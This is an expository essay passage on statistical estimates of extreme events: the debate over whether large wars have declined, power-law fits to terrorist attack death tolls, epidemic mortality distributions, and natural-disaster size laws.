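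Both units depend on an assumption when used to judge whether humanity has become less warlike. Absolute counts are a fair measure only if additional people don't lead to additional wars. Richardson, whose work inspired the stationary view, took a position in between. In his model, if people stayed equally warlike, the number of wars would grow in proportion to world population raised to the power 0.57, so an eightfold increase in population would produce about 3.3 times as many wars. His data for 1820 to 1949 showed a slight fall, which he cautiously took to suggest that humanity had become less warlike.

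The evidence for a decline in war is weakest in absolute death tolls, the figures we need to forecast how many people a future war would kill. Deaths per head of population can be used for that forecast only if we also know how the size of wars depends on population. Clauset sees little evidence that war size rises in proportion to population.

### Where to put the break

Moving the break from 1945 to 1950 puts the Korean War and the main phase of the Chinese civil war in the earlier period. Spagat and van Weezel's figures show how much a single war can matter. With the break at 1945, three of the 362 earlier wars on Gleditsch's list killed at least 52 people per 100,000 of world population, and none of the 212 later wars did. If later wars were as likely as earlier ones to be that deadly, the chance of seeing none would be 17%. Lowering the threshold to 51 adds the Chinese civil war to the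 later group, and the chance of seeing so few rises to 47%.

Choosing the date of a possible change after looking at the data, for instance by placing it just after the deadliest war on record, biases the analysis towards finding a decline. Searching for the best date by computer doesn't remove the problem, because some date will always fit best. In her doctoral thesis, *Wars and Whales* (2018), the Oslo statistician Cunen acknowledges that her group's method assumes exactly one abrupt change. She recommends also estimating the size of the change, and says her group should perhaps have tested whether there was any change before looking for its date.

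An independent reason for choosing the date would help. Spagat and colleagues point to Cold War scholars who saw the Korean War as a turning point, including the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued this in 1980, long before anyone ran these tests. But the changes Jervis attributed to the war include high defence budgets, large armies in Europe and anti-communist commitments around the world. These suggest that something important changed around 1950, but not that wars would become smaller.

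The fairest test uses wars that began after someone had proposed that war was declining. The historian John Lewis Gaddis coined the term "long peace" in 1986. Between 1992 and 2011, Project Mars lists five wars that rank in the deadliest quarter of its list, compared with about six expected at the average rate since 1800. This difference is almost no evidence of a decline in large wars, although all five began before 1998.

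### The tail or the whole distribution

Clauset fits his power law only to wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, whereas Cunen and colleagues model all 95 wars. Using every war makes the estimates more precise, but a change among medium-sized wars can then look like evidence about great wars. Using only the tail avoids this problem but leaves very few wars to compare.

Even within the tail, the evidence for a decline depends on whether researchers compare the exponents or the share of very deadly wars. Spagat and van Weezel fitted separate power laws to the interstate wars before and after the end of 1945 and got almost identical exponents, 0.54 and 0.55. But about 10% of the earlier wars killed at least 800,000 soldiers, compared with perhaps 5% of the later ones.

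The later figure depends on a handful of wars with uncertain tolls. Spagat and colleagues say that the Correlates of War figure for battle deaths in the Iran–Iraq War of 1980 to 1988 is at least twice the true number. That figure makes it the third-largest war on the list, and lowering it would make the later period look more peaceful.

In her thesis, Cunen proposes to narrow the disagreement by running Clauset's simulation test with the Oslo group's models of the whole distribution. If the test still found no change, the different conclusions would come from the test rather than from how each side models the death tolls.

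### How long the evidence will take

Clauset estimates that the long peace would have to last about another century to become statistically significant. He gets this figure by extending his simulated histories beyond 2003. In each future year, a war begins with a probability that matches the historical rate, and its death toll comes from the historical distribution. He compares the running total of large wars in these histories with the total if the long peace continues, at one large war every 12.8 years. The long peace becomes significant when 95% of the simulated totals are higher than the total under continued peace. If no large wars happened after 2003, it would become significant only a few decades sooner.

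The length of the wait depends partly on where the count starts. Clauset's totals run from 1823, so the many large wars of 1914–1939 offset the later shortage. If the count starts in 1940, the chance of so few large wars by 2003 is about 6%, as calculated earlier. Another 13 years at the same pace, with seven more wars, one of them large, would have brought it below 5%. This shorter wait is valid only for someone with an independent reason to start in 1940.

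Braumoeller's figures also imply a wait of centuries. If each war has a 2% chance of matching the intensity of the First World War, as he estimates, the chance of seeing no such war would stay above 5% until 149 wars had passed. Counting from 1945, at one war every 1.91 years, that would take until about 2230.

Spagat and van Weezel object to treating statistical significance as all-or-nothing. If a hundred more peaceful years would be enough to reject a constant risk, fifty would be some evidence against it. They also point out that the data can't reject a much more optimistic hypothesis, in which wars with more than 5 million battle deaths became extremely rare after 1945. No later war came close to that size, so the record fits both an unchanged tail and one that has almost disappeared.

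Spagat and colleagues calculated how large a change their test could miss. For wars of all sizes, it would probably miss a fall of 10% or 20% in the rate. For wars above the median toll, it would usually detect a fall of 40% or 50%, but would not usually detect a fall of 30%.

The same calculation is much less encouraging for wars with more than 100,000 soldiers killed. At the pre-1951 rate, we would expect about four such wars between 1951 and 2011, so the result would be statistically significant only if there were none. If the true rate had halved, the test would detect the fall 13% of the time. Even a 90% fall would go undetected about a third of the time.

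### Wars since 2003

Clauset's data end in 2003, Gleditsch's list in 2007 and Project Mars in 2011, so none of these studies includes Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. UCDP has more recent figures and uses a low threshold of 25 battle-related deaths a year.

| Year | Conflicts involving a state | Conflicts between states | Deaths from organized violence, as first published |
|---|---|---|---|
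| 2023 | 59 | 2 | 154,000 |
| 2024 | 61 | 4 | almost 160,000 |
| 2025 | 65 | 8 | 244,600 |

The numbers of conflicts involving a state and of conflicts between states in 2025 were the highest since 1946, according to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026). Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2025) gives the conflict totals for the two previous years. *Organized Violence 1989–2023, and the Prevalence of Organized Crime Groups*, by Davies, Engström and colleagues, gives a still higher total for 2022, at 310,000 deaths.

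Recent totals can change substantially. Davies, Pettersson and Sollenberg put the 2024 total at almost 160,000, but PRIO, which uses UCDP's data, now puts it at 188,000. Counts of conflicts also depend on definitions. SIPRI's *Global trends in armed conflict* reports six armed conflicts between states in 2025, not eight.

PRIO describes all 245,000 deaths in 2025 as battle-related, but that total includes about 76,500 civilians killed in deliberate attacks, mostly in Sudan, and about 14,500 people killed in fighting between non-state groups. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict Trends*, puts battle deaths in conflicts involving a state at about 153,000, and reports more such deaths in the past five years than in the previous twenty combined. These figures are strong evidence that the calm of the early 2000s has ended, but much weaker evidence about the chance of a world war.

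The record number of conflicts provides almost no information about the tail, because most conflicts are small. Only 13 of the 65 in 2025 reached 1,000 battle-related deaths. A yearly death total also doesn't measure the severity of a single conflict, since it adds many conflicts together and splits long wars across years.

The war in Ukraine belongs in the tail. UCDP counts at least 94,700 deaths there in 2025, or 62% of the world's battle-related deaths, but at that rate the war would take about 176 years to reach the battle deaths of the Second World War. Adding a war with 500,000 battle deaths to Clauset's 51 wars would only lower his exponent from 0.53 to 0.52, so his forecast of great wars would barely change.

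The years 2004–2025 fit a decline in large interstate wars slightly better than a constant risk. About three wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths would have begun in that period at the average rate since 1823, and 1.7 at the slower rate of 1940–2003. The war in Ukraine appears to be the only one that did. This evidence is weak, because the chance of one or no such wars is about 21% at the faster rate and 49% at the slower one. It also leaves out civil wars, and Rustad notes that fighting between states continued in 2026 with a war between the United States and Iran.

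### What would move each side

Wars over the next few years could affect the case for a decline. Spagat and colleagues calculate that if four wars from the deadliest quarter of the Project Mars range occur between 2012 and 2031, there will be no statistically significant fall in that group. The war in Ukraine is almost certainly one, and the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region from 2020 to 2022 is probably another. If fewer than four occur, people who believe the risk is constant would have to explain a significant fall among fairly large wars, not only among small ones.

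For larger wars, one new war would be much stronger evidence than decades without one. Clauset's best fit puts the chance of a war as deadly as the Second World War at 0.46% per year. Another fifty years without such a war would shift the odds towards a risk one-tenth as high by a factor of only 1.23, while one such war would shift them towards Clauset's estimate by a factor of ten.

Large but less extreme wars would provide evidence sooner. If no war between states with at least 26,625 battle deaths began for fifty years, the odds would shift by a factor of about 15 in favour of the slower rate of 1940–2003 over the average rate since 1823. If seven began in that time, the odds would shift by a factor of nearly three towards the average rate.

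## Terrorist attacks and other mass-casualty violence

Researchers have data on thousands of terrorist attacks but only dozens of wars, so the tail exponent should be easier to estimate for terrorism. Even so, published estimates of the chance of an attack as deadly as that of 11 September 2001 range from almost zero to more than 50%.

*On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) uses a database that the RAND Corporation started and the National Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism (MIPT) took over in 1998. By June 2006 it listed more than 28,000 attacks since 1968, 9,101 of them fatal. Each entry covers one target in one city on one day, so the attacks of 11 September are three entries, the largest being New York with 2,749 deaths. For the 547 attacks that killed at least 12 people, the density exponent is 2.38, so a = 1.38, with a standard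 error of 0.06.

With that exponent, attack tolls have a finite mean but an infinite variance, because a is between 1 and 2. The 0.53 for interstate wars implies an infinite mean, as does the 0.80 that the 2007 paper gives from an older fit. Attacks that kill ten times as many people are about 24 times rarer, while wars ten times as deadly are only 3.4 times rarer. This is probably because an attack usually ends within hours and can kill only the people within reach, while a war can escalate for years and draw in more states.

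The finite mean depends on which attacks the database includes. Until 1998 it listed mostly international attacks, for which a later analysis gives a = 0.92. When the compilers began adding large numbers of domestic attacks, the exponent rose from about 1 to about 1.5. Anyone unaware of the change could have concluded that terrorism had become less prone to extreme death tolls.

Clauset and colleagues also compared weapons and countries, this time counting injuries as well as deaths.

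| Type of attack | Attacks with casualties | a | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| In OECD countries (mostly rich) | 1,244 | 1.02 | 0.09 |
| In other countries | 9,634 | 1.51 | 0.07 |
| Explosives | 4,869 | 1.52 | 0.07 |
| Firearms | 4,603 | 1.37 | 0.05 |
| Knives | 254 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Fire | 133 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chemical or biological | 19 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Other or unknown | 1,000 | 1.17 | 0.09 |

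Terrorist attacks are rarer in OECD countries than elsewhere, but their death tolls have a heavier tail. Eight countries, led by Turkey and France, account for 84% of the OECD attacks, so Clauset and colleagues doubt that wealth alone explains the difference and suspect political reasons.

### The historical chance of an attack like 11 September

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked whether the New York attack was an outlier. The next-largest attack in their data, a set of truck bombings in Iraq in 2007, killed about 500 people. They removed the New York attack from the record, which left 13,273 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007, and drew 10,000 bootstrap samples from the rest. They fitted a tail to each sample and calculated

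1 − F(2,749)^(n + 1),

where F(2,749) is the fitted probability that an attack above the threshold kills fewer than 2,749 people, and n is the number of attacks above the threshold in that sample. The extra 1 stands for the attack they had removed. The average over all samples is their estimate of the chance of at least one attack that deadly in the forty years.

They repeated this with two alternatives to the power law, the log-normal and the stretched exponential. The tail of the stretched exponential falls as exp(−λx^β) with β below 1, which is slower than an exponential but eventually faster than any power law.

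| Tail model | Threshold | Chance, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law | chosen anew for each sample | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 10 deaths | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 10 deaths | 11% | 6–17% |

The 2007 paper had rejected the log-normal, but a likelihood-ratio test on the tail could not distinguish between the three curves. Clauset and Woodard therefore report a range of 11–35%. They conclude that the attack was not an outlier, because every estimate is well above their 1% cut-off.

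They call this conclusion highly robust, and the estimated chance did exceed 1% in all their checks, but the estimates varied widely. Fitting each type of weapon separately and combining the results gave 56%. The Global Terrorism Database, which defines terrorism more broadly, gave 53%, with an interval from 12% to 85%. For attacks in OECD countries, the estimate was 3% with a fitted threshold and 23% with a threshold of 10 deaths.

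The journal published six comments on the paper, each titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. Reich and Porter (2013) fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the same data, again leaving out the New York attack.

| Threshold | Attacks above it | Shape ξ | Chance of an attack like New York | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 deaths | 853 | 0.56 | 9% | 3–18% |
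| 50 deaths | 102 | 0.34 | 1% | 0–7% |
| 100 deaths | 33 | −0.03 | about 0 | 0–0.2% |

They prefer a higher threshold because small attacks may come from a different process, and they question whether 853 attacks are really comparable to 11 September. They draw an analogy with rainfall in the southern United States, where ordinary thunderstorms produce most of the rain but tropical storms produce most of the extremes, so thunderstorm data may be a poor guide to the worst floods.

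Mohler (2013) found a related problem among attacks with explosives, where the fitted power law fits the 40 to 50 deadliest poorly. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov method for choosing a threshold can overlook such a misfit because it looks at the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative curves, which is often small in the far tail. At a death toll that only 1% of observed events exceed, for example, the gap can't be more than about 1 percentage point unless the fitted curve puts a larger share of events above that toll. When Mohler let the exponent change at 80 deaths, the estimated chance of an attack with explosives as deadly as the 2001 attack on New York fell from 37% to about 4%. The evidence for the change is modest (p = 0.07), and he chose the 80-death cutoff by eye.

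The intervals may also be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) applied Clauset and Woodard's method to simulated data in six set-ups. In two of them, the 90% intervals contained the true probability only 64% and 71% of the time. In one of these two, the data came from a generalized Pareto distribution and the threshold was estimated, and the method tended to choose too low a threshold and too heavy a tail.

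These criticisms weaken the claim that ordinary attacks predict extreme ones, but they don't justify a near-zero forecast for extreme attacks, because the September 11 attack in New York did happen. If it came from a separate process, that process produced one such attack in forty years, and a curve fitted without it can't be used to estimate how often others will occur.

### The forecast for 2012–2021 and its outcome

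For their forecast, Clauset and Woodard put the New York attack back into the data and considered three rates of terrorism. The actual rate had been very unstable, rising from 180 deadly attacks in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The share of attacks that killed at least ten people stayed near 8% throughout.

| Deadly attacks per year | Power law | Stretched exponential | Log-normal |
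|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 12% | 7% | 4% |
| 2,000 | 46% | 31% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 94% | 82% | 64% |

The rate of attacks matters more here than the choice of curve. Gill (2013) doubts that one unchanging process produced the attacks since 1968, because home-grown terrorism declined in Western Europe while it spread in Eastern Europe and India. White (2013) illustrates the danger of assuming a constant rate with assassinations of American presidents. A forecaster in 1864 would have expected none over the next forty years, but there were three. Someone using the previous forty years to forecast in 1902 would have expected about five in the twentieth century, but there was only one more.

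No single attack between 2012 and 2021 reached 2,749 deaths under the database's rule of one target, one place and one day. At 2,000 attacks a year, the chance of that outcome was 54% under the power law and 81% under the log-normal, so the absence of such an attack favours the log-normal by a factor of only 1.5. Attacks were probably more frequent, since the Global Terrorism Database has several thousand deadly attacks a year for the middle of the decade. At 5,000 a year, the chances fall to about 21% and 59%, which raises the factor to 2.7 but is still weak evidence for the log-normal.

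The result also depends on what counts as one terrorist attack. Schoenberg (2013) notes that many events could equally count as battles or wars, and that it can be hard to tell where one event ends and the next begins. Islamic State's assault on the Yazidis around Sinjar in Iraq in August 2014 killed roughly 3,000 people, including those who died while besieged on a mountain. Someone who treats it as a single attack would say the forecast event occurred.

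Attacks in the 2020s raise the same difficulty. Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, fewer than half as many as died in New York on 11 September 2001. The one-target rule would split the Hamas-led attack into many entries, the largest for a music festival where nearly 400 people died. The Rapid Support Forces killed thousands when they took the Sudanese city of El Fasher in October 2025, but most researchers would count those deaths as part of Sudan's civil war.

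Later events count against the lightest of the fitted tails. Islamic State's massacre of captured recruits at Camp Speicher in Iraq in June 2014 killed more than 1,000 people, perhaps as many as 1,700. Under Reich and Porter's fit above 100 deaths, an attack that kills more than 100 people has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of killing at least 1,000. The fit is very uncertain, though, and at the upper end of their interval for ξ the chance is about 1 in 120.

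### Why attack sizes might follow a power law

Clauset and Woodard, in their *Rejoinder* (2013), give the power law some priority because it is the only one of these curves with published explanations of how terrorism could produce it. This reason depends on how good those explanations are. Clauset and Woodard add that a simple curve is less likely to overfit a small tail.

Clauset, Young and Gleditsch proposed the first of these. In their model, the potential death toll of an attack grows exponentially with planning time, while the chance that the plan survives falls exponentially, because the state may catch the planners or they may give up. The tail exponent a is then the rate at which plans fail divided by the rate at which the potential toll grows. (The paper inverts this ratio, but the stated assumptions give the version here.) If the potential toll doubles every month and half the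 remaining plans fail every month, a is 1. If 62% fail each month, a is 1.4, close to the observed value. Nobody has measured either rate, so the model shows only that a power law could arise this way.

In 2005, the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues proposed a second explanation, known as fusion–fission, in which fighters belong to clusters that merge and break up. In the version described in *Explaining conflict violence in terms of conflict actor dynamics* (Tkacova, Idler and colleagues, 2023), the model repeatedly picks two fighters at random. If they are on the same side, their clusters merge. If they are enemies, the clusters fight, both lose people and the smaller one breaks up. Cluster sizes settle into a power law with a density exponent of 2.5, or a = 1.5. Death tolls follow the same power law if they are proportional to cluster size and large clusters fight as often as small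 ones. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) makes clear that the step from cluster sizes to death tolls is an assumption.

The general version of the theory loosens the prediction of 1.5 to a = 1.5 + δ, where δ can lie anywhere from about −1 to 1, depending on whether large clusters hold together better than small ones. Every exponent in the table of weapons and countries above falls within the resulting range of about 0.5 to 2.5, so the value of an exponent can hardly refute the theory.

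Tkacova and colleagues tested the theory on 3,303 deadly events in the Colombian conflict from 1989 to 2018. For the whole country they found a = 1.54, very close to the prediction. When they split the data into 21 subsets, by seven regions and three periods, a ranged from 0.79 to 4.34. The highest value is outside the theory's range, but it comes from a tail of nine events and has a standard error of about 1.4. Of the 21 subsets, 18 passed the goodness-of-fit test, but most have fewer than 100 events in the tail, so passing is only weak evidence for a power law.

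Tkacova and colleagues attribute the variation to how unequal the two sides were in each region. In the model, a greater imbalance makes large battles rarer and raises the exponent a. They use the exponent as a proxy for the imbalance, so properly testing the explanation would require a separate measure of each side's strength.

*Patterns in conflict dynamics in Yemen and Syria*, which Johnson co-wrote, provides much weaker support. Its exponents are mostly in the predicted range, but the power law fits the data badly. Of nine periods, only one, in Syria between November 2024 and March 2025, has a p-value above 0.1. The p-values for the five Yemen periods range from about 10⁻⁸ down to 10⁻⁹². The paper describes the statistical support as "lower than desirable" and attributes this to the small number of events and the quality of the reporting. Treating death tolls as continuous probably also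 causes some of the misfit, because the thresholds are only 1 to 13 deaths and many tolls are tied at the smallest values.

In another model, from Clauset and Gleditsch's *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations*, each attack attracts recruits, who form new cells and plan further attacks in parallel. The delay before the next attack then shrinks in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of attacks so far, so the tenth delay is a tenth of the first. Data on nearly 400 organizations from 1968 to 2008 fit this acceleration, but larger and more experienced organizations did not carry out deadlier attacks. Growth can therefore explain why the rate of terrorism changes so quickly, but not why the death tolls are heavy-tailed. The finding is also hard to reconcile with the fusion–fission model, which ties the death toll to the number of fighters, although a cluster that fights together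 can be much smaller than its organization.

### From ordinary attacks to biological or nuclear ones

A fitted power law gives a probability for any death toll, including tolls that only a biological or nuclear weapon could cause. With a = 1.4 and a threshold of 10 deaths, one in ten million attacks above the threshold would kill at least a million people. Clauset and Woodard's data have about 25 such attacks a year, which implies one that kills at least a million people every 400,000 years. If a is 1.2, as in the 15% of their samples with a threshold of 4 or 5 deaths, the interval falls to about 40,000 years.

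The estimated risk is much higher if only chemical and biological attacks are counted. With a = 0.5 and 19 attacks in 38 years, an attack with a million casualties, mostly injuries, would occur about every 2,000 years. But that figure is unreliable. One attack, the release of sarin in the Tokyo subway, accounts for 5,012 of the roughly 5,200 recorded casualties, and Clauset and colleagues say that 5,012 is itself too high. Moving a by two standard errors in either direction gives a chance between about 1 in 4 and 1 in 250,000 that one such attack reaches a million casualties. Clauset and Woodard, counting deaths only, estimate a 2.3% chance over forty years of a chemical or biological attack at least as deadly as the September 11 attack in New York, with an interval from 0 to 8.5%.

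The more basic objection is that attacks with a new weapon follow a different process. Mohler asks whether attacks with knives or guns could ever cause 10,000 or 100,000 casualties, as a single power law implies. If they can't, the thousands of such attacks in the record provide no information about that part of the tail. The proposed mechanisms also support this objection. In the planning model, the toll stops growing at a limit that may depend on the weapon. The fusion–fission model links deaths to the number of fighters, but that relationship would not hold for a nuclear weapon or a contagious disease, because a few people could use either to kill very many.

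It is clearer to treat each type of weapon w separately. If r_w is the yearly rate of attacks with that weapon, the expected number of attacks per year that kill at least x people is

Σ r_w · P_w(X ≥ x).

Conventional weapons add almost nothing to this sum for attacks that kill a million people, so the total depends on the rate and severity of attacks that have never happened. Suppose terrorists used a nuclear weapon or a contagious pathogen once every 5,000 years on average, with a 10% chance each time of killing a million people. That alone would cause one such catastrophe every 50,000 years, eight times as often as the curve with a = 1.4 predicts. Forty years of data would almost certainly include no such attack, so we can't use the record to judge whether the assumed rate is too high or too low.

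The objection therefore gives no reason to think the true risk is lower than the extrapolated one. It means an estimate has to come from evidence about who wants such weapons, how likely they are to obtain them and how many people the weapons would kill. Natural epidemics provide some evidence of how many people a contagious disease used as a weapon would kill.

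## Epidemics, natural disasters and industrial accidents

The Black Death killed about 137.5 million people by the middle estimate, almost twice the toll of the Second World War. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, list it among 72 epidemics that each killed at least 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. The median toll is 76,000 and the average is 4.9 million. The four deadliest epidemics (the Black Death, the plague of Justinian, the Spanish flu and AIDS) account for 82% of the total deaths in the list.

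Cirillo and Taleb used the same method as for wars, including the transformation that removes the upper limit. For the 25 epidemics with at least 200,000 deaths, they estimated a shape parameter ξ of 1.62, so a is 0.62 and the mean would be infinite if nothing limited the toll. With a limit of 7.7 billion deaths, the shadow mean is 20.1 million, compared with a sample mean of 13.9 million.

The standard error of ξ is 0.52, more than four times as large as for wars. A true ξ of 1, the border of an infinite mean, lies only 1.2 standard errors below the estimate. Cirillo and Taleb concede in a footnote that more data from the upper tail could show the mean to be finite, but they prefer to treat it as infinite. Their table lists only 133,500 deaths from COVID-19, the figure in April 2020, so the disease fell below the threshold. Countries have since reported more than 7 million deaths, which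 would put it among the ten deadliest on the list.

### A log-normal that looks like an infinite mean

Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, fitted a log-normal truncated below 1,000 deaths to all 72 epidemics and obtained a p-value of 0.95. A power law passed the same test only above about 33,000 deaths, with an exponent of 0.34 and a p-value of 0.21. The 0.21 is not very informative by itself, because his procedure picks the lowest threshold at which the p-value exceeds 0.20.

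Corral then tested whether the log-normal, which has one more parameter, fits significantly better than a power law. The improvement isn't significant for the 21 largest epidemics, those above about 350,000 deaths, but becomes significant once the tail includes smaller ones. The result for the top 21 doesn't show that the largest epidemics follow a power law, because log-normal data produce the same result. In *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020), a longer paper, Corral drew ten artificial samples from his log-normal, and a power law fit the largest values adequately in every one. The number of values it fit ranged from 3 to 68 and averaged 23.

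He also used the artificial samples to check the diagnostic plots. Each sample has 72 tolls, ranked in the same order as the real epidemics. The largest toll comes eleventh, for example, because the Black Death is eleventh on the list. Cirillo and Taleb had taken the maximum-to-sum plot as a sign of an infinite mean and the mean-excess plot as a sign of a power-law tail. Both plots look the same for the artificial tolls as they do for the real ones, although the artificial tolls were drawn from a log-normal distribution, which has a finite mean and no power-law tail.

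They look the same because this log-normal is so wide that one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of about 37. Half of its mean comes from epidemics with more than 14 billion deaths, and only about one epidemic in 5,000 is that large. A sample of 72 will almost never contain one, so its average stays far from the true mean and jumps with every record death toll, as it would if the mean were infinite. Fitting a generalized Pareto distribution doesn't help tell them apart. Belzile and Davison's formula gives a best-fitting ξ for this log-normal of 2.6 at a threshold of 200,000 deaths and still slightly above 1 at a billion.

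Finally, Corral argues that the exponent has no stable value. It rises from 0.34 for epidemics with more than 33,000 deaths to 0.45 for those with more than 364,000, and passes 1 at the highest thresholds. A log-normal produces such a rise because its tail keeps getting steeper. But the increase from 0.34 to 0.45 is only about one standard error, and on Cirillo and Taleb's figures the exponent passes 1 only at thresholds that leave five or fewer epidemics.

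Gaps in the record could also produce the rise because, as with wars, missing small events make the tail look too heavy when the threshold is low. The list has only one epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death. Only two of the 17 epidemics with fewer than 10,000 deaths are in the older half of the list. Corral names ten missing epidemics in Spain alone, each of which killed more than 10,000 people. He repeated the analysis for 1485 to 2000, when the record is more even, and got similar results, but he thinks this period has similar gaps.

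Corral also gives a theoretical reason to expect a power law. In the simplest model of contagion, each infected person infects R others on average. If R is below 1, outbreaks die out and their sizes have an exponential tail. If R is above 1, an outbreak either dies out early or grows without limit. If R is exactly 1, sizes follow a power law with a = 0.5. Real epidemics may end up near R = 1 because people take precautions as deaths mount, which lowers R. Corral calls the model highly idealized, and other patterns of contagion would change the exponent.

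### What the choice of curve changes

Suppose an epidemic has already killed a million people. The fitted curves give these chances that it goes on to kill many more.

| Curve | At least 100 million deaths | At least 1 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Corral's log-normal | 7.6% | 1.2% |
| Cirillo and Taleb's generalized Pareto, with upper limit | 7.5% | 1.8% |
| Power law fitted above 364,000 deaths (a = 0.45) | 13% | 4.5% |
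| Power law fitted above 33,000 deaths (a = 0.34) | 21% | 9% |

Of the 18 recorded epidemics that killed at least a million people, one (5.6%) killed more than 100 million. Corral's log-normal nearly matches Cirillo and Taleb's curve, although the log-normal has a finite mean and the curve has one only because of the upper limit. The two power laws differ from that curve much more, even though they are more closely related to it. For forecasts of this kind, the threshold and the exact shape of the curve matter more than whether its mean is finite.

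A finite mean can still be worryingly high. Corral calculated the expected total death toll of an epidemic that has already killed a million people. The 18 recorded cases average about 20 million deaths. The log-normal gives more than 100 million, which he thinks is exaggerated, and a power law with a < 1 gives infinity. Half of the log-normal's mean comes from tolls larger than the world population, so it needs an upper limit as much as the power law does.

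### Intensity and changing rates

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, avoid the upper limit on total deaths by measuring an epidemic's intensity, which is the number of deaths divided by world population and by the epidemic's duration in years. Intensity has no fixed maximum, because a disease could in principle kill everyone within a month.

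The dataset contains 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, of which 182 have known durations and death tolls. It excludes later epidemics and any ended by vaccines or effective treatments, so that intensity, measured in deaths per 1,000 people per year, reflects the disease and how it spread. About 38% of the epidemics had an intensity above 0.001. Above that threshold, a generalized Pareto distribution with ξ = 1.40 fits over nearly four orders of magnitude, which gives a = 0.71. This exponent describes intensity, so it isn't directly comparable with an exponent for total deaths. For example, AIDS has killed tens of millions of people, but over decades, so its intensity is far lower than that of a flu pandemic with the same toll.

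Marani and colleagues assume that this distribution stays the same over time but let the number of epidemics vary. If n epidemics occur in a year and P(i) is the chance that one of them stays below intensity i, the chance that at least one reaches i is

1 − P(i)ⁿ.

They average this over the numbers actually observed in each 20-year window. For 2000 to 2019 the results are as follows.

| Intensity | Deaths per 1,000 people per year | Average interval | Chance per year |
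|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 as observed | 0.33 | 59 years | 1.7% |
| COVID-19 without control measures | 2.63 | 209 years | 0.5% |
| Spanish flu | 5.7 | 400 years | 0.25% |

The second row assumes that lockdowns and other measures cut deaths to an eighth of what they would otherwise have been. The paper's best-known figure, a 38% chance of experiencing a pandemic like COVID-19 in one's lifetime, is based on this row and a 100-year lifetime. Duke-NUS's *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought* instead applies the 38% to a pandemic with COVID-19's observed impact. At 1.7% a year, the chance of such a pandemic over 100 years would be about 82%.

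The yearly number of epidemics varied ninefold over the period, so the average interval for an epidemic as intense as the Spanish flu was 91 years around 1918 and is 400 years now. A standard model with a constant rate gives 235 years at every date. Marani and colleagues acknowledge that some of the variation comes from changes in how people monitored and reported disease, especially early in the record. The present rate could also rise. They cite evidence that new diseases emerged increasingly often between 1940 and 2000, partly because of environmental change, and calculate that a tripling of today's rate would shorten the interval for an epidemic like the Spanish flu to 127 years. The tripling is a scenario that their own record doesn't establish.

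Estimates of how often epidemics occur depend heavily on what counts as an epidemic. The more recent *Global, regional, and national impact of epidemic disasters on health workforce equality* records 1,185 epidemics between 1990 and 2019, or about 40 a year, with increases in many poorer countries. Marani and colleagues merge outbreaks of the same disease that overlap in time, so their results imply fewer than one epidemic a year for 2000 to 2019. Combining the higher count with their distribution of intensity would overestimate the frequency of great pandemics by a factor of about fifty.

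### Natural disasters

For natural disasters, scientists can measure the physical size of an event separately from the deaths it causes. The best-known law for physical size is for earthquakes. Gutenberg and Richter found in the 1940s that earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. Each unit also multiplies the seismic moment, a measure of the size of the rupture, by about 32, so frequency follows a power law in moment with a = 2/3. Rough values of a for other hazards are very different.

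| Hazard | Physical size | Approximate a | What limits the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes | seismic moment | 0.67 | length and depth of faults |
| Volcanic eruptions | erupted volume | 1 for very large eruptions, higher for the largest | magma that can collect in one chamber |
| River floods | peak flow | 5 to 10 | rain that can fall on one river basin |
| Tropical storms | wind speed | no power-law tail | heat available from the ocean |

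These exponents describe quantities measured in different units, which limits the comparison. If deaths grew with the cube of a river's flow, an exponent of 6 for flow would become 2 for deaths. In general, if deaths are proportional to size raised to the power k, an exponent of a for size becomes a/k for deaths.

With a = 2/3, earthquakes would release an infinite amount of energy on average, which is impossible. The seismic moment is the stiffness of the rock multiplied by the area of fault that breaks and the distance it slips, and faults have a finite length and depth. A magnitude 10 earthquake would need a rupture several thousand kilometres long. Seismologists therefore often use a tapered Gutenberg–Richter law,

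P(moment ≥ m) = (m/m₀)^(−a) · exp(−(m − m₀)/m_c), for m ≥ m₀,

where m₀ is the threshold and m_c the corner moment, the size at which the curve starts to bend down sharply. Suppose the corner is at magnitude 9. Compared with a pure power law, the taper then lowers the chance of exceeding magnitude 8 by only 3%, but it lowers the chance of exceeding magnitude 9 by 63% and magnitude 9.5 by 99.6%. Small and medium earthquakes reveal almost nothing about where the bend is.

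Geology provides independent evidence about that bend, whereas the only firm limit on war deaths is the world population. It is still easy to set the limit on earthquake size too low. Japan's official hazard assessments had not allowed for a magnitude 9 earthquake off the country's north-eastern coast before one struck there in March 2011.

The number of deaths depends at least as much on who lives nearby and in what buildings as on the size of the event. The magnitude 7.0 earthquake in Haiti in 2010 killed more than 100,000 people. Six weeks later, an earthquake in Chile with about 500 times the seismic moment killed around 500. The 1985 eruption of Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia was small, but its mudflows killed some 23,000 people. The far larger eruption of Pinatubo in the Philippines in 1991 killed fewer than 1,000, largely because the authorities had evacuated the area.

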